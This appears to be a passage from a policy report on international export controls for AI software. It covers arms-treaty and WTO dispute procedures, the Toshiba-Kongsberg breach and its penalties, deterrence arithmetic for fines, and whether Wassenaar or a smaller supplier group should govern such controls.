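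Consultation can also fail when everyone has the facts. In 2000 Russia planned to supply fuel to the Tarapur nuclear reactors in India. India did not have all its nuclear facilities under international inspection, so Russia relied on an exemption for safety. At a special NSG meeting that December, 32 of the 34 members declared that the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia shipped the fuel the following month. The dispute was partly about what the safety exemption meant, and nobody in the group had the authority to decide that.

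### Dispute clauses in arms treaties

Two arms treaties have dispute clauses, but neither lets one state take another to court without its consent. Under Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states that disagree about the treaty must consult each other and try to settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. They can use the treaty's own bodies or, if both agree, go to the International Court of Justice. The Executive Council can offer to mediate, call on the states to start a settlement procedure and recommend a deadline for it. The Council and the conference of all members can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, with the UN General Assembly's permission.

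A separate clause, Article IX, is stronger. It lets a member ask another to clear up a doubt about its compliance, and requires an answer within ten days. In October 2021, 45 members used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied promptly, but largely with questions of its own, and the two sides never agreed on what had happened.

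The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is weaker still. Article 19 requires members to consult, but any further step, from mediation to arbitration, requires both sides to agree, and a government that has approved a doubtful sale has little reason to do so. No state appears to have taken a dispute to arbitration under the treaty.

| Procedure | What one state can do without the other's consent | Force of the result |
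|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XIV | Demand consultation and raise the dispute with the treaty's bodies | Depends on the method the parties choose |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 19 | Demand consultation | Depends on the method the parties choose |
| World Trade Organization | Obtain a panel | Binding once members adopt the report |

### The security exception at the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a stronger procedure, but it covers only some of these disputes. Its rules on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), broadly prohibit restrictions on exports as well as imports, so a state can bring a case if it thinks a control is protectionist or objects to being refused a sale. No WTO rule requires a state to refuse a sale, so a state can't bring a case about an undercut.

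A government defending an export control would rely on GATT Article XXI. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in three situations:

- the action relates to nuclear materials;
- it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
- the member takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

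The article also lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests. For decades governments disagreed about whether the words "which it considers" let the state concerned decide everything for itself.

A World Trade Organization panel first ruled on the national security exception in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way through Russia to Central Asia. Russia replied that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel disagreed. It held that it could decide for itself, as a matter of fact, whether an emergency existed, and it described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. A state could largely define its own essential security interests, as long as it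 did so in good faith and its measures were at least plausibly connected to those interests. The state could also judge whether the measures were necessary.

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency and its restrictions were plausibly connected to that emergency. The ruling gave governments wide but not unlimited discretion in a real conflict.

In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about the steel and aluminium tariffs that the first Trump administration had imposed in 2018. The United States argued that worldwide overcapacity in the metals was weakening an industry that its defence depended on. The panels found that the overcapacity was not a war or a comparable emergency, so the security exception in Article XXI did not excuse the tariffs.

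The United States replied that each state judges its own security and that the WTO has no authority to review that judgment. On this reading, a panel should only record that a member has invoked the article. The wording partly supports this argument, since "which it considers" could govern the whole sentence. But then the three listed situations would hardly matter, because a government could claim that any tariff met one of them.

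Export controls on AI would probably fare better than the steel tariffs. A government could point to an item's military uses and rely on the clause about supplying a military establishment, which does not require an emergency. However, WTO members disagree about whether downloaded software is a good or a service. The WTO's agreement on services has a nearly identical security exception, but several of the agreement's main duties apply only to sectors that a member has agreed to open.

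### China's semiconductor complaint

China has started a case that could test this. On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, it requested consultations over American controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the provisions China cited, including the GATT ban on export restrictions and the duty to treat all members alike.

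A complainant can normally ask for a panel after 60 days. In early 2026 USTR still listed the case as pending, with no panel. China may have doubted it would win, or may not have wanted a narrow reading of an exception it needs for its own export controls. It could also expect very little from winning.

A panel report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it, which happens almost automatically unless one side appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three judges to hear a case. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear a new appeal. A losing government can therefore keep a report from becoming binding by appealing it, as the United States did with the steel rulings in January 2023.

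The United States appealed another WTO ruling this year, after China successfully challenged American tax credits for clean energy. Reuters' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026) reported on 30 January that the panel had recommended withdrawing the measures by 1 October. The United States appealed on 24 February, according to South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). China had waited nearly two years for the ruling, and the appeal suspended it after 25 days. Members are discussing reform, but before a meeting in June they still had to narrow down the options, according to World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India*.

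### Whether rulings should bind

The best argument for binding rulings is that they protect smaller members. If the United States and Estonia disagree about an Estonian company's software and nobody can decide between them, the United States will usually get its way, because it can threaten to restrict far more trade. A tribunal at least makes the United States give reasons. In the 1990s Costa Rica won a WTO case against American limits on its underwear exports, and the limits ended soon afterwards.

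Binding rulings make governments' promises more credible. An exporter will accept a refusal more readily if it expects a tribunal to rule against a foreign government that lets a rival make the sale. Its own government then faces less pressure to approve doubtful exports before another government does. Without a tribunal, each government must guess how the others will behave, and the most suspicious may stop cooperating first.

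However, many states would refuse to join a tribunal with compulsory jurisdiction. Only about 75 of the UN's 193 members accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. A tribunal for AI exports that neither the United States nor China accepted would have no authority over the countries that develop the most capable models.

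Governments would also have to disclose intelligence or risk losing the case. Italy may know from an informant that the police force wants to spy on journalists. Telling the arbitrators could get the informant killed, but without that evidence South Korea's approval looks reasonable. A government that expects this choice will either stay out of the tribunal or insist on an exception as broad as Article XXI.

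A binding ruling does not guarantee compliance. The United States lost a case over duties on Japanese hot-rolled steel in 2001. It acknowledged in USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2025) that it had yet to address some of the recommendations, and it was still filing progress reports the following April, according to USTR. Losing parties also dispute what compliance requires. EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026) describes steps the EU had taken after rulings on palm-oil biofuels, while Third World Network reports that Malaysia and Indonesia sharply challenged its compliance.

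The case for binding rulings is strong in disputes about facts and procedure, but weak in disputes about whether a particular buyer is dangerous. A government can accept a finding that it should have consulted Italy, or that two programs do the same job, without giving up control of its security policy. It is much less likely to let foreign arbitrators order it to license an export, and they should not have that power, because software can't be taken back once the buyer has downloaded it.

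### Designs between consultation and a court

A technical panel could settle many disputes by answering one factual question, such as whether a South Korean tool does essentially what an Italian one does. Similarly, under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 between India and Pakistan, a neutral expert decides listed technical questions and a court of arbitration hears legal ones. In 2007 the neutral expert, a Swiss engineer, approved most of the design of India's Baglihar dam but required some changes, and both countries accepted the result.

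The arrangement worked less well when India and Pakistan disagreed about which questions were technical. In a later dispute over two other dams, India asked for the expert and Pakistan for the court, and in 2022 the World Bank started both procedures. India boycotted the court, and in 2025 it suspended its participation in the Indus Waters Treaty after a terrorist attack. A software body should choose in advance who will decide which questions are technical, perhaps the chair of a standing list of arbitrators.

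Procedures for hearing secret evidence could help when a government's case rests on intelligence it won't disclose to the other side. British courts sometimes let a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, see secret material on behalf of someone who may not see it. The advocate can challenge the evidence but generally can't discuss it with that person after seeing it, which makes it hard to find out whether there is an innocent explanation. WTO panels in the dispute over Airbus and Boeing subsidies kept the companies' most sensitive data on isolated computers in secure rooms. This arrangement would suit model evaluations and training records better than an informant's name, which a government might not be willing to show to any foreign lawyer.

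Arbitration with a fixed deadline would deal with both delay and blocked appeals. In 2020 the EU, China and other WTO members agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, who aim to finish within 90 days. The first award, on Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, met that deadline in 2022. The United States has not joined, so China cannot use the arrangement for its semiconductor complaint against the US.

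Ninety days is still long for software. The procedure could take 56 days: two for a government to report its refusal, 14 for members to consult, ten for a technical panel and 30 for arbitrators. Members would have to choose the arbitrators beforehand, since governments can spend months arguing over names. The seller should wait until the end of the procedure for model weights, but could go ahead with less dangerous programs after 26 days, once the technical panel had reported.

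A buyer outside the group has made no agreement with the members, so it needs a different way to challenge a refusal. One possible model is the appeal process for the UN's sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. Since 2009 people on the list have been able to petition an independent ombudsperson, who questions them, asks governments for evidence and, where governments agree, reads confidential material. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides otherwise or a committee member sends the case to the Security Council. Most completed petitions have led to removal.

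An ombudsperson for software could ask a government to reconsider a refusal based on mistaken identity or an outdated notice, but could not make it grant a licence. Outside states could then complain to someone other than the government that had refused them, though they would still have no say over the list.

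## Responding to breaches

Once a government or an arbitrator has established that a company illegally exported a controlled program, someone has to respond to the company and perhaps to the government that let the program leave. Only states can punish the company, because fines and prison sentences require police, prosecutors and courts. An international body can pressure the government, but it must first work out whether officials were deceived, careless or complicit.

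CoCom had no power to punish anyone, and its decisions did not legally bind its members. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, American officials dealt with allied governments' breaches privately and at a high diplomatic level, if they dealt with them at all.

This secrecy could favour the country that broke the rules. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government at first refused, but later asked CoCom for an exception because the Soviet Union could get such presses from France. The French had exported theirs without asking CoCom and never admitted it, so CoCom rejected the American request.

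### The Battle Act

The United States had tried to supply the missing penalty itself. The Battle Act of 1951 required it to end aid to any country that allowed exports of embargoed goods to the communist bloc. The president could continue the aid if ending it would be "clearly detrimental to the security of the United States". No ally ever lost its aid under the act, partly because a president could cite CoCom's exceptions as grounds for continuing it.

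In 1949 American aid to Western Europe came to $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and that trade had grown to $2.5 billion, so the threat to cut off aid was much weaker. The threat may have deterred some sales in the early years, and the State Department's annual report to Congress, which named the countries, products and values involved, may have done so too. But cutting off aid would have weakened the allies that the embargo was meant to protect, and their governments presumably knew that.

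### What Toshiba and Kongsberg sold

CoCom's best-known breach began after John Walker, whose spy ring sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union, revealed that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation looked for machines that could make quieter propellers. It contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, which approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba Corporation.

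The parties signed five contracts in 1981, under which Toshiba Machine would supply four milling machines and Kongsberg Trading, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, the computers that guided them. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives the price of the machines as $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across. The machines could move along nine axes at once, and CoCom's rules prohibited selling machine tools with three or more.

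Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian plant. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the company fitted the machines with simpler controls before shipping them in 1983, and Kongsberg's employees restored the prohibited capability in Leningrad. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sent four five-axis machines worth $10.7 million, describing them as drilling machines. Some employees later justified the sales by saying that companies in other countries were breaking the rules too.

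Nobody has reliably measured the damage. Wrubel cites a Pentagon official's estimate that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to restore its lead, while King's College London collected figures ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Soviet navy was also making its own advances.

### A year of denials

Japanese and Pentagon officials gave different accounts of how the sales were discovered. Japanese officials said that in December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, demanded money for his silence and wrote to CoCom when he did not get it. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues.

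Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) records that after Kumagai's disclosure, those involved agreed to destroy documents and send the ministry a false report. A law firm hired by Toshiba Corporation to investigate also found that insiders had silenced whistleblowers, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

The Japanese government took about a year to accept the accusation. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal, gives the sequence:

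- In the first half of 1986, the United States presented intelligence about the machines, and Japan denied the allegations.
- In December, a senior Pentagon official returned with better evidence. Japan rejected it, using information supplied by Toshiba.
- In January 1987, the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway soon began a serious investigation, but Japan issued another denial.
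- In April, after reports in the American press, Japan opened its own investigation. It admitted the breach between May and July.

Japan's officials may have been deceived when they approved the exports, though Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that ministry staff had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get round the rules. The officials had less excuse for relying on the company's own account after an ally had challenged it. A software body should give an accused government a deadline for examining the company's records itself, and treat a refusal as a breach by the government.

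Some accusations will remain unproven even after a proper investigation. In August 1987 the CIA told American officials that it had strong but inconclusive evidence against Toshiba Corporation itself over sales of microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe. Japan investigated and denied any wrongdoing. The CIA article warns that intelligence agencies will often know who broke the rules without being able to prove it in court. A licensing office can still act on such evidence by refusing the company's next application or asking for more information about the buyer.

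### What the three governments did

Japan acted quickly once it accepted that a breach had occurred. *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (Office of Management and Budget, 1987) includes a chronology of Japan's actions. Police raided 14 offices and homes on 30 April 1987. On 15 May the government barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year. It also barred C. Itoh, the trading house that had handled the exports, from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. Wako Koeki, which had brought the parties together, received a warning letter. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned in July.

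The criminal penalties were tiny. In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000, which was about 1/2,000 of the value of the first four machines. The court sentenced two managers to ten months and a year in prison, but put them on probation instead.

Prosecutors could not charge anyone over the machines because a three-year time limit had expired before the arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The convictions were instead for cutter heads, computer programs and manuals that the company sent in the summer of 1984, after Soviet engineers complained about the machines. Japanese law allowed fines of up to three times the value of an illegal export, so a timely prosecution over the first four machines could have led to a fine of about 12 billion yen.

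Norway had an even shorter time limit for prosecution of two years. It expired on 4 June 1987, by which time police had investigated eight people and charged one. The government closed Kongsberg Trading, and the parent company's chief executive lost his job. The government then proposed a ten-year limit and prison sentences of up to five years. That September, Japan raised its maximum prison sentence from three years to five and its maximum trade ban from one year to three.

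Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The Senate voted to ban imports from both corporate groups for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that this would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate. American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts also lobbied against the ban. Apple, for instance, had no other supplier for one of its printers.

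The law Congress passed in August 1988 was narrower. For three years, it banned imports from the two subsidiaries and barred the US government from buying from them. The order reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* extended the purchasing ban to both parent companies, with some exceptions. The import ban covered only the subsidiaries, so Toshiba Corporation could still sell televisions and computers to the American public.

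CoCom's members met in Paris in January 1988 and agreed to enforce their controls more strictly while shortening the list of controlled items. The Associated Press's *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reported that each country would still enforce the controls under its own laws. A working group then defined the elements of an effective licensing and enforcement system, and members submitted analyses of their own systems. According to the National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991), the members agreed in June 1990 to meet the whole standard by April 1991.

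That deadline came more than four years after the United States presented its evidence at the Paris meeting. The standard was still an improvement, because some members had badly neglected export controls. Wrubel cites a comparison in which Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office alone had 488. But CoCom gained no power to penalise members that fell short of the standard.

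### How treaties put pressure on governments

Several treaties have what CoCom lacked, a series of increasingly serious responses to a government that breaks the rules.

Under CITES, the endangered-species convention, a committee of members can recommend that all the others suspend trade in listed species with an offender. In March 2023, CITES announced such a suspension against Mexico, which had not produced an adequate plan to stop illegal fishing for the totoaba. The nets used to catch this fish also drown the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise. The suspension ended within about three weeks, after Mexico submitted a better plan, but enforcing such a plan at sea takes much longer.

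The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals combines penalties with help. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the 1996 deadline to stop making CFCs, the main group of these chemicals. The other members restricted its exports of them, and foreign donors later helped pay to close its factories. Production ended in December 2000, about five years late. The penalties would not have paid for the closures, but without them the aid might have rewarded Russia for the delay.

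Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a breach. They can also recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, and refer the most serious cases to the United Nations. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. The Syrian government still did not give a full account of its stockpile. Syria's cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew that government in December 2024.

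The International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. Iran kept expanding its enrichment programme for years, and accepted strict limits in 2015 after the United States and Europe had imposed much heavier sanctions of their own. Referral is also of little use against a permanent member of the Council or a state that a permanent member protects.

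The right response to a software breach depends on why the government failed to prevent it. If the government has no one who can examine a server, the other members should send trainers and set a deadline. If it is protecting a profitable company, they should take away something it values. It probably would not mind losing its vote much. A CITES-style suspension, in which every member required a licence to send the country any listed software, would cost its companies business and leave it with less software to pass on.

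### Enforcement by one powerful state

For now, the United States does much of this work alone, mainly through its control of advanced chips. Its November 2026 rule on remote access, which also repealed the unenforced control on model weights, shows how far one country's controls can extend.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese or other restricted companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in American chip controls, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work among several buildings.

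A data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later gives the restricted companies more than the threshold amount. A data centre that was already doing so when the rule took effect has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it doesn't, it faces restrictions on future exports. Foreign chip factories, like exporters and data centres, must investigate their customers.

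The rule also puts pressure on governments. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists what it may do about them:

- restrict imports from the country;
- require new licences for exports of advanced chips to it;
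- lower its status in the American export control system;
- put the foreign companies and people involved on a trade blacklist, or temporarily ban exports to them.

Much of the case for this kind of enforcement is its speed, since the United States did not have to ask the 41 other Wassenaar members before its rule took effect. The United States can also reach companies abroad, because its controls cover many chips made in other countries with American technology. In April 2018 it barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had broken US sanctions and then lied about disciplining the employees responsible. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations, which no supplier regime has ever had the power to force a company to do.

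However, the ZTE case also shows how selective such enforcement can be. President Trump intervened during trade talks with China, and the ban ended in July 2018 after the company agreed to pay a further $1 billion and replace its leadership. A country that sees a penalty negotiated away may reasonably conclude that it should prepare an offer rather than improve its controls. The 2026 rule gives it further grounds for suspicion. American-headquartered companies are exempt from the new licence requirement in the five named countries if exporters file reports, so American and Malaysian data centres in the same city face different rules. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, whose concerns extend well beyond export licensing, directed the rule's drafting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence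 Technology* (2026).

Allies have resented this approach for decades. The National Academies panel of 1987 concluded that when the United States controlled exports from its allies' territory, it signalled mistrust and offended their sovereignty. The panel also thought such controls ineffective, because if a government could not stop a doubtful sale by a local company, officials in distant Washington were unlikely to do better.

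Foreign customers can respond by avoiding American technology. *COCOM* (Lewis, 1990) cites a 1989 task force report warning that American companies could find it harder to sell to European firms, or work with them, if Washington kept its controls on re-exports. American rules later prevented satellites with controlled American parts from flying on Chinese rockets, so a European manufacturer built one without those parts, and China launched it in 2007. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than satellite parts, which gives the United States more time, but each new restriction increases the reward for replacing them.

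The American approach also works only when American goods are involved. The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale included none, so Congress had to punish the companies through trade restrictions instead. The United States would face the same problem with a model that a foreign developer had trained and sold without American chips, software or cloud services.

### How large a penalty has to be

A company that is considering an illegal export can compare its gain with the penalty it expects. If the gain is G and the chance of punishment is q, then on average a penalty F makes the export unprofitable only if

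F > G / q.

If a breach would gain $10 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $100 million to deter it, assuming that detection always leads to punishment. If half of the detected cases fail because evidence is lacking or a time limit has expired, the chance of punishment falls to 5%.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to deter a gain of $10 million |
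|---|---|
| 50% | More than $20 million |
| 25% | More than $40 million |
| 10% | More than $100 million |
| 5% | More than $200 million |
| 1% | More than $1 billion |

By this standard, the penalties in the Toshiba case were weak. King's College London estimates that a one-year trade ban cost Toshiba Machine more than $100 million in lost exports, while its illegal sales were worth about $28 million. If both kinds of sale were equally profitable, losing $100 million in exports would have deterred the company only if it thought it had at least a 28% chance of being punished, and the court's fine barely changes that threshold.

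Penalties for illegal exports need to be larger relative to the sale price for software than for physical goods, because copying a program costs almost nothing and most of the price is profit. By 1987 American law allowed fines on companies of up to five times the value of an illegal export. A machine tool sold for $10 million might bring in $2 million of profit, so with a one-in-ten chance of punishment, a fine above $20 million would be enough to deter the sale. The maximum fine of $50 million is well above that. For software sold at the same price, almost the whole $10 million is profit, so the fine would have to be nearly $100 million, about twice the maximum.

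A very large fine may not deter a company that cannot pay it. If a start-up with assets of $40 million faces a fine of $100 million, its owners may be willing to let it go bankrupt. Prosecutors can threaten its managers with prison, and a regulator can bar them from running another company. It may be better to raise the chance of detection above 25%, because a fine the company can pay would then be enough to deter it. Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine would help. So would a time limit for bringing a case that starts when the authorities discover the breach, because an illegal copy can stay hidden for years.

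These calculations do not apply to a government that orders the export itself. Its officials do not expect their own prosecutors to charge them, and they may value an alliance or a weapons deal more than any trade the country would lose.

### After the weights have gone

After the milling machines arrived, the Soviet Union still depended on its suppliers for replacement parts, corrected programs and technicians, and had signed a five-year service agreement. When the sale became public, Norway had Kongsberg end its support for equipment already delivered, and Japan stopped Toshiba Machine from sending spare parts. Withdrawing this support could make the machines harder to keep running, although neither government could get them back.

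A buyer with a copy of a model's weights can keep using them without the seller's help, because the files don't wear out. The buyer can also make more copies before anyone notices the first. A court can order the buyer to delete the weights, but no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. Fining the exporter may deter future sales, but the buyer still has the weights.

Governments should therefore punish dangerous carelessness before any weights leave. An auditor can detect a missing or unreliable access log, or a system that lets one engineer copy a whole model alone, far more easily than a hidden copy abroad. If a company saves $10 million by neglecting its security and an audit has a 50% chance of catching it, a penalty above $20 million would make the neglect unprofitable. For an illegal export with the same gain but a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $100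 million.

If a leak would cause $1 billion of harm, and better security would cut its yearly probability from 5% to 1%, the improvement is worth up to $40 million a year. A company may not spend that much voluntarily, because most of the harm would fall on other people, but a licence can require it to.

If the weights escape anyway, the first few days should go to limiting the damage. The government should tell the other members what the model can do, so that they can warn the owners of vulnerable systems and get known flaws fixed. Members can also deny the buyer newer models and technical help, and make it harder for the buyer to get chips. These measures may make the copy less useful over time, but they will not stop a buyer who needs it for only one attack.

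## Whether Wassenaar could do this or a new agency is needed

Wassenaar should keep writing the common list, because no other body has its experts or a list that so many national laws already follow. Its members can't expect it to do much more while Russia can block every decision. A smaller group of supplier states could start most of the other jobs within a year or two. Legally binding rulings and inspectors with a right of entry would need a treaty, which would have to include both the United States and China to matter for AI.

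| Job | Extend Wassenaar | Smaller group of suppliers | Treaty agency | Divide among existing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising the list | Experienced, but any member can block | Faster, without China | Fast if states accept majority votes | Stays with the supplier regimes |
| Ruling on coverage | Advisory panel | Panel that members promise to follow | Binding rulings | No suitable body exists |
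| Deciding exceptions | Consultation before a sale | Joint review of the most dangerous items | Joint review with a fixed deadline | Stays with national authorities |
| Monitoring | Voluntary reviews | Reviews as a condition of membership | Inspectors with a right of entry | AI institutes can test models, but nobody audits exporters |
| Settling disputes | Consultation | Consultation and a technical panel | Arbitration | Arbitration if both sides agree |
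| Responding to breaches | Joint measures, which the offender can block | Loss of easier access to members' exports | A series of agreed penalties | Security Council, subject to vetoes |

### What Wassenaar's Plenary could change

Wassenaar's specialists have been negotiating software definitions for three decades. When they change an entry, licensing offices in dozens of countries know how to apply the new text. CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which are not members, have adopted similar controls. A new body would need years to build this expertise and acceptance, and exporters would meanwhile have to check their products against two lists.

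Many useful reforms need no treaty, because Wassenaar's members can change their political commitments whenever they all agree.

| Change | Is a Plenary decision enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing software entries several times a year | Yes | The members set their own calendar |
| Advisory rulings on coverage | Yes | National authorities would keep the last word |
| Consultation before an undercut | Yes | Other supplier regimes have this rule without a treaty |
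| Reviews of members' licensing and enforcement | Yes | The Financial Action Task Force does this without a treaty |
| Majority votes on numerical limits | Partly | Members could promise to follow the vote, but a state that broke its promise would break no law |
| Inspections of companies | Only by invitation | Inspectors need a legal right of entry |
| Binding arbitration and penalties | No | States would have to accept a legal obligation |

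Wassenaar would need Russia's agreement to make any of these changes, and that would be difficult to get. According to CSIS, Russia sees its membership as a source of international status and a way to keep the group from turning against it. It might accept an advisory panel, since it could ignore the advice. It is much less likely to accept reviews of its own licensing, or a voting rule under which the other 41 members could overrule it. Willing members could set up a panel among themselves, but they would probably have to pay for it separately, because Wassenaar's budget also needs consensus.

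Expelling Russia is not a realistic alternative. Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, so Russia would have to agree to its own removal. CSIS also warns that an attempt might alienate other members and lead to a "minus several" group. It found few precedents for expelling a state from a multilateral body. In the example it gives, the South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016 over human rights.

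Bringing China into Wassenaar may be harder than dealing with Russia's membership. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, so it does not reject supplier regimes on principle. It applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime the same year, but the members never agreed to admit it. If China joined Wassenaar, it would gain a veto over the control list and receive other members' refusal notices, many of which presumably concern Chinese buyers. The United States would have good reason to stop sending those notices, and the group would lose some of the information that makes it useful.

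### What consensus produced in Geneva

Recent talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, suggest what consensus can achieve when the main powers disagree. Governments held the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, as Wassenaar does. The convention had 128 parties in 2024, according to Scher and colleagues.

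On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The governments reached agreement by leaving open whether the rules would be binding.

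Governments negotiating by consensus on autonomous weapons took 13 years to agree on a mandate to draft a text, which is due 15 years after the discussions began. Most governments had been ready to move faster. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject and three, including Russia, voted against it.

Governments that wanted to ban landmines bypassed the same convention. In 1996 its members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban mines altogether. That October, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban separately, and 122 states signed one in December 1997, only 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

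The landmine case is encouraging for anyone who wants a smaller group on software exports. But refusing to export a program achieves very little if the buyer can get an equivalent from China, whereas a country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer even if Russia keeps its mines.

### A smaller group of suppliers

"Wassenaar minus one" is the common name for a group of Wassenaar members without Russia. Since Russia is so unlikely to be expelled, the members who want such a group can either found a new regime or leave Wassenaar as it is and coordinate their national controls.

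The fullest case for a new regime comes from Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department under President Obama. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, proposed adding a regime to the existing ones, to identify four things:

- items that the existing regimes can't list because of Russia's veto;
- items outside those regimes' mandates that warrant strategic controls, particularly on China and Russia;
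- items used for human rights abuses anywhere in the world;
- unlisted items, and activities, that support end uses and end users of concern.

This remit fits software better than Wassenaar's does. Phone-hacking tools would come under human rights, so members would not have to show that the tools improve anyone's military capabilities. Model weights could come under strategic controls, and the word "activities" might cover remote access to an AI model. Wolf wants allies to be able to control services as well as goods, but many of them would need new laws to do so.

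Wolf cites the Australia Group as evidence that such a group would work. It is the only one of the four main regimes with neither Russia nor China as a member, and he credits their absence for its recent success in adding controls on peptide synthesisers, marine toxins and other items. The Australia Group also decides by consensus and has as many member countries as Wassenaar, so the important difference seems to be who the members are. The group's subject probably helps too, since few governments want to defend the sale of equipment for making biological weapons.

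A new regime could also be much smaller. If each member has a 1% chance of objecting, a proposal passes 89% of the time in a group of 12, compared with 66% in a group of 42. Twelve governments could meet every month, and would probably be more willing to share intelligence.

Several governments have begun to coordinate their national controls without founding a new agency, but they have not coordinated the timing. According to CSIS, France imposed its controls on 2 February 2024 and Norway followed on 3 October. If a French and a Norwegian company had sold the same program, a buyer turned away in France would have had eight months to download it from Norway. States that coordinate software controls should start them on the same date, and preferably keep that date secret until it arrives.

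Industry groups disagree about who should set the controls. CSIS reports that VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 German and European engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar's members to apply the controls they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish trade associations wanted the EU to have its own regime. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU pointed out that smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules, a problem that would get worse if several small groups of countries each kept a separate list.

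European governments do not want to join a regime that openly targets China, because they expect China to treat it as a provocation and retaliate against their trade and investment. Wolf accepts that allies are sceptical. He argues that they will adopt the new controls only if they believe the controls serve their own security, not just to help American industry. He suggests rewarding members with lower trade barriers and better market access, which the United States would have to be willing to grant.

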